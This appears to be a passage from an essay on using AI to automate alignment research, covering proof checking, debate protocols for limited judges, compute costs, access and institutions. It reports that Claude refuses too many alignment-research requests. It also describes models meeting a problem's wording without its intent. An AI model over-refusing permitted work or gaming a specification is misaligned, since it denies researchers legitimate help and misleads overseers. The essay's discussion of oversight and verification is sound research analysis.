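A mathematical proof avoids most of this. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about approximate solutions, came with a certificate for the proof checker Lean. Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, and she and other specialists still needed weeks to understand the proof. An alignment researcher may not need to understand every step, but does need to know that the theorem is about the right thing, and a proof checker can't establish that. For example, the printed network version of ARC's conjecture had an error in the number of inputs. An AI could correctly refute that statement without showing anything about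 whether neural networks have hidden reasons for behaving well.

When checking is scarce, a new problem whose solutions only a few experts can judge may do the field more harm than good, because AI can generate solutions faster than the experts can read them. A formulation that replaces an uncheckable question with checkable ones is especially valuable. UK AISI is pursuing this aim in its work on debate protocols, looking for ways a limited judge can reach correct conclusions about the claims of much more capable systems. A solution would be valuable beyond the problem itself, because it would make other automated research easier to trust.

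### Computing power, access and institutions

The cost of research by AI varies enormously between problems. OpenAI's October results took about three hours of computing each. But according to Aaronson, its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, cost at least about $15 million. The £27 million behind UK AISI's Alignment Project would pay for two efforts at that cost, or for the model costs of about 37,000 searches like those of Chen, Wen and Kirchner.

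The earlier model applies again when attempts are expensive, with large computing runs in place of teams, and most new formulations would go unused. But if an attempt costs a few hundred dollars, there is little reason not to try every problem that has a cheap test, so even an average formulation is worth something.

Even researchers who can pay for an AI model cannot always use it as they need to. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 kept Kirgis and colleagues from testing it, and Africa reports that Claude refuses too many requests for help with alignment research. Anne Broadbent, who worked with a student to give the cryptography problem its modern form, worries in Scientific American about "haves and have-nots". The group of mathematicians that advises AI companies on releasing such results wants researchers to have enough computing power to pursue their own questions, instead of only working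 to understand what the laboratories choose to solve.

A researcher without access to the strongest models may do better to propose problems than to compete at solving them. As the cryptography problem showed, the proposer doesn't need to own the system that finds the answer. But this works only if someone with access thinks the problem is worth giving to a model, so a proposer should find out early whether a laboratory would take it up.

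A more general doubt is whether research done by AI will make much difference unless the organisations around it change. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that structural barriers limit automated alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes some forecasters' expectation that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, once AI is capable enough to do it. Africa gives a small example from Anthropic, which said the remaining obstacles to automation were partly due to missing context and tools, and responded with shared documents and better tooling.

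If institutions are the main constraint, another formulation or solution will not help much by itself, because it may go unused. A funder would then do better to support a problem whose answer a particular organisation has agreed to act on, such as how to design a test that a company will run before it releases a model. Even a very good problem that AI could solve quickly may have to wait if no organisation has agreed to use the answer.

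Peer review can put new formulations in particular at a disadvantage. Kothari, Meka and Raghavendra say that reviewers often mark down papers with new concepts because the proofs are not technically deep. They propose a separate track at the main theory conferences for short papers that introduce definitions, questions or theories. Authors would supply a Lean certificate instead of written proofs, and reviewers would ignore how hard the proofs were. Alignment funders could adapt this by asking applicants to submit a problem statement with a record of a strong model's attempts to satisfy its wording without addressing the concern behind it.
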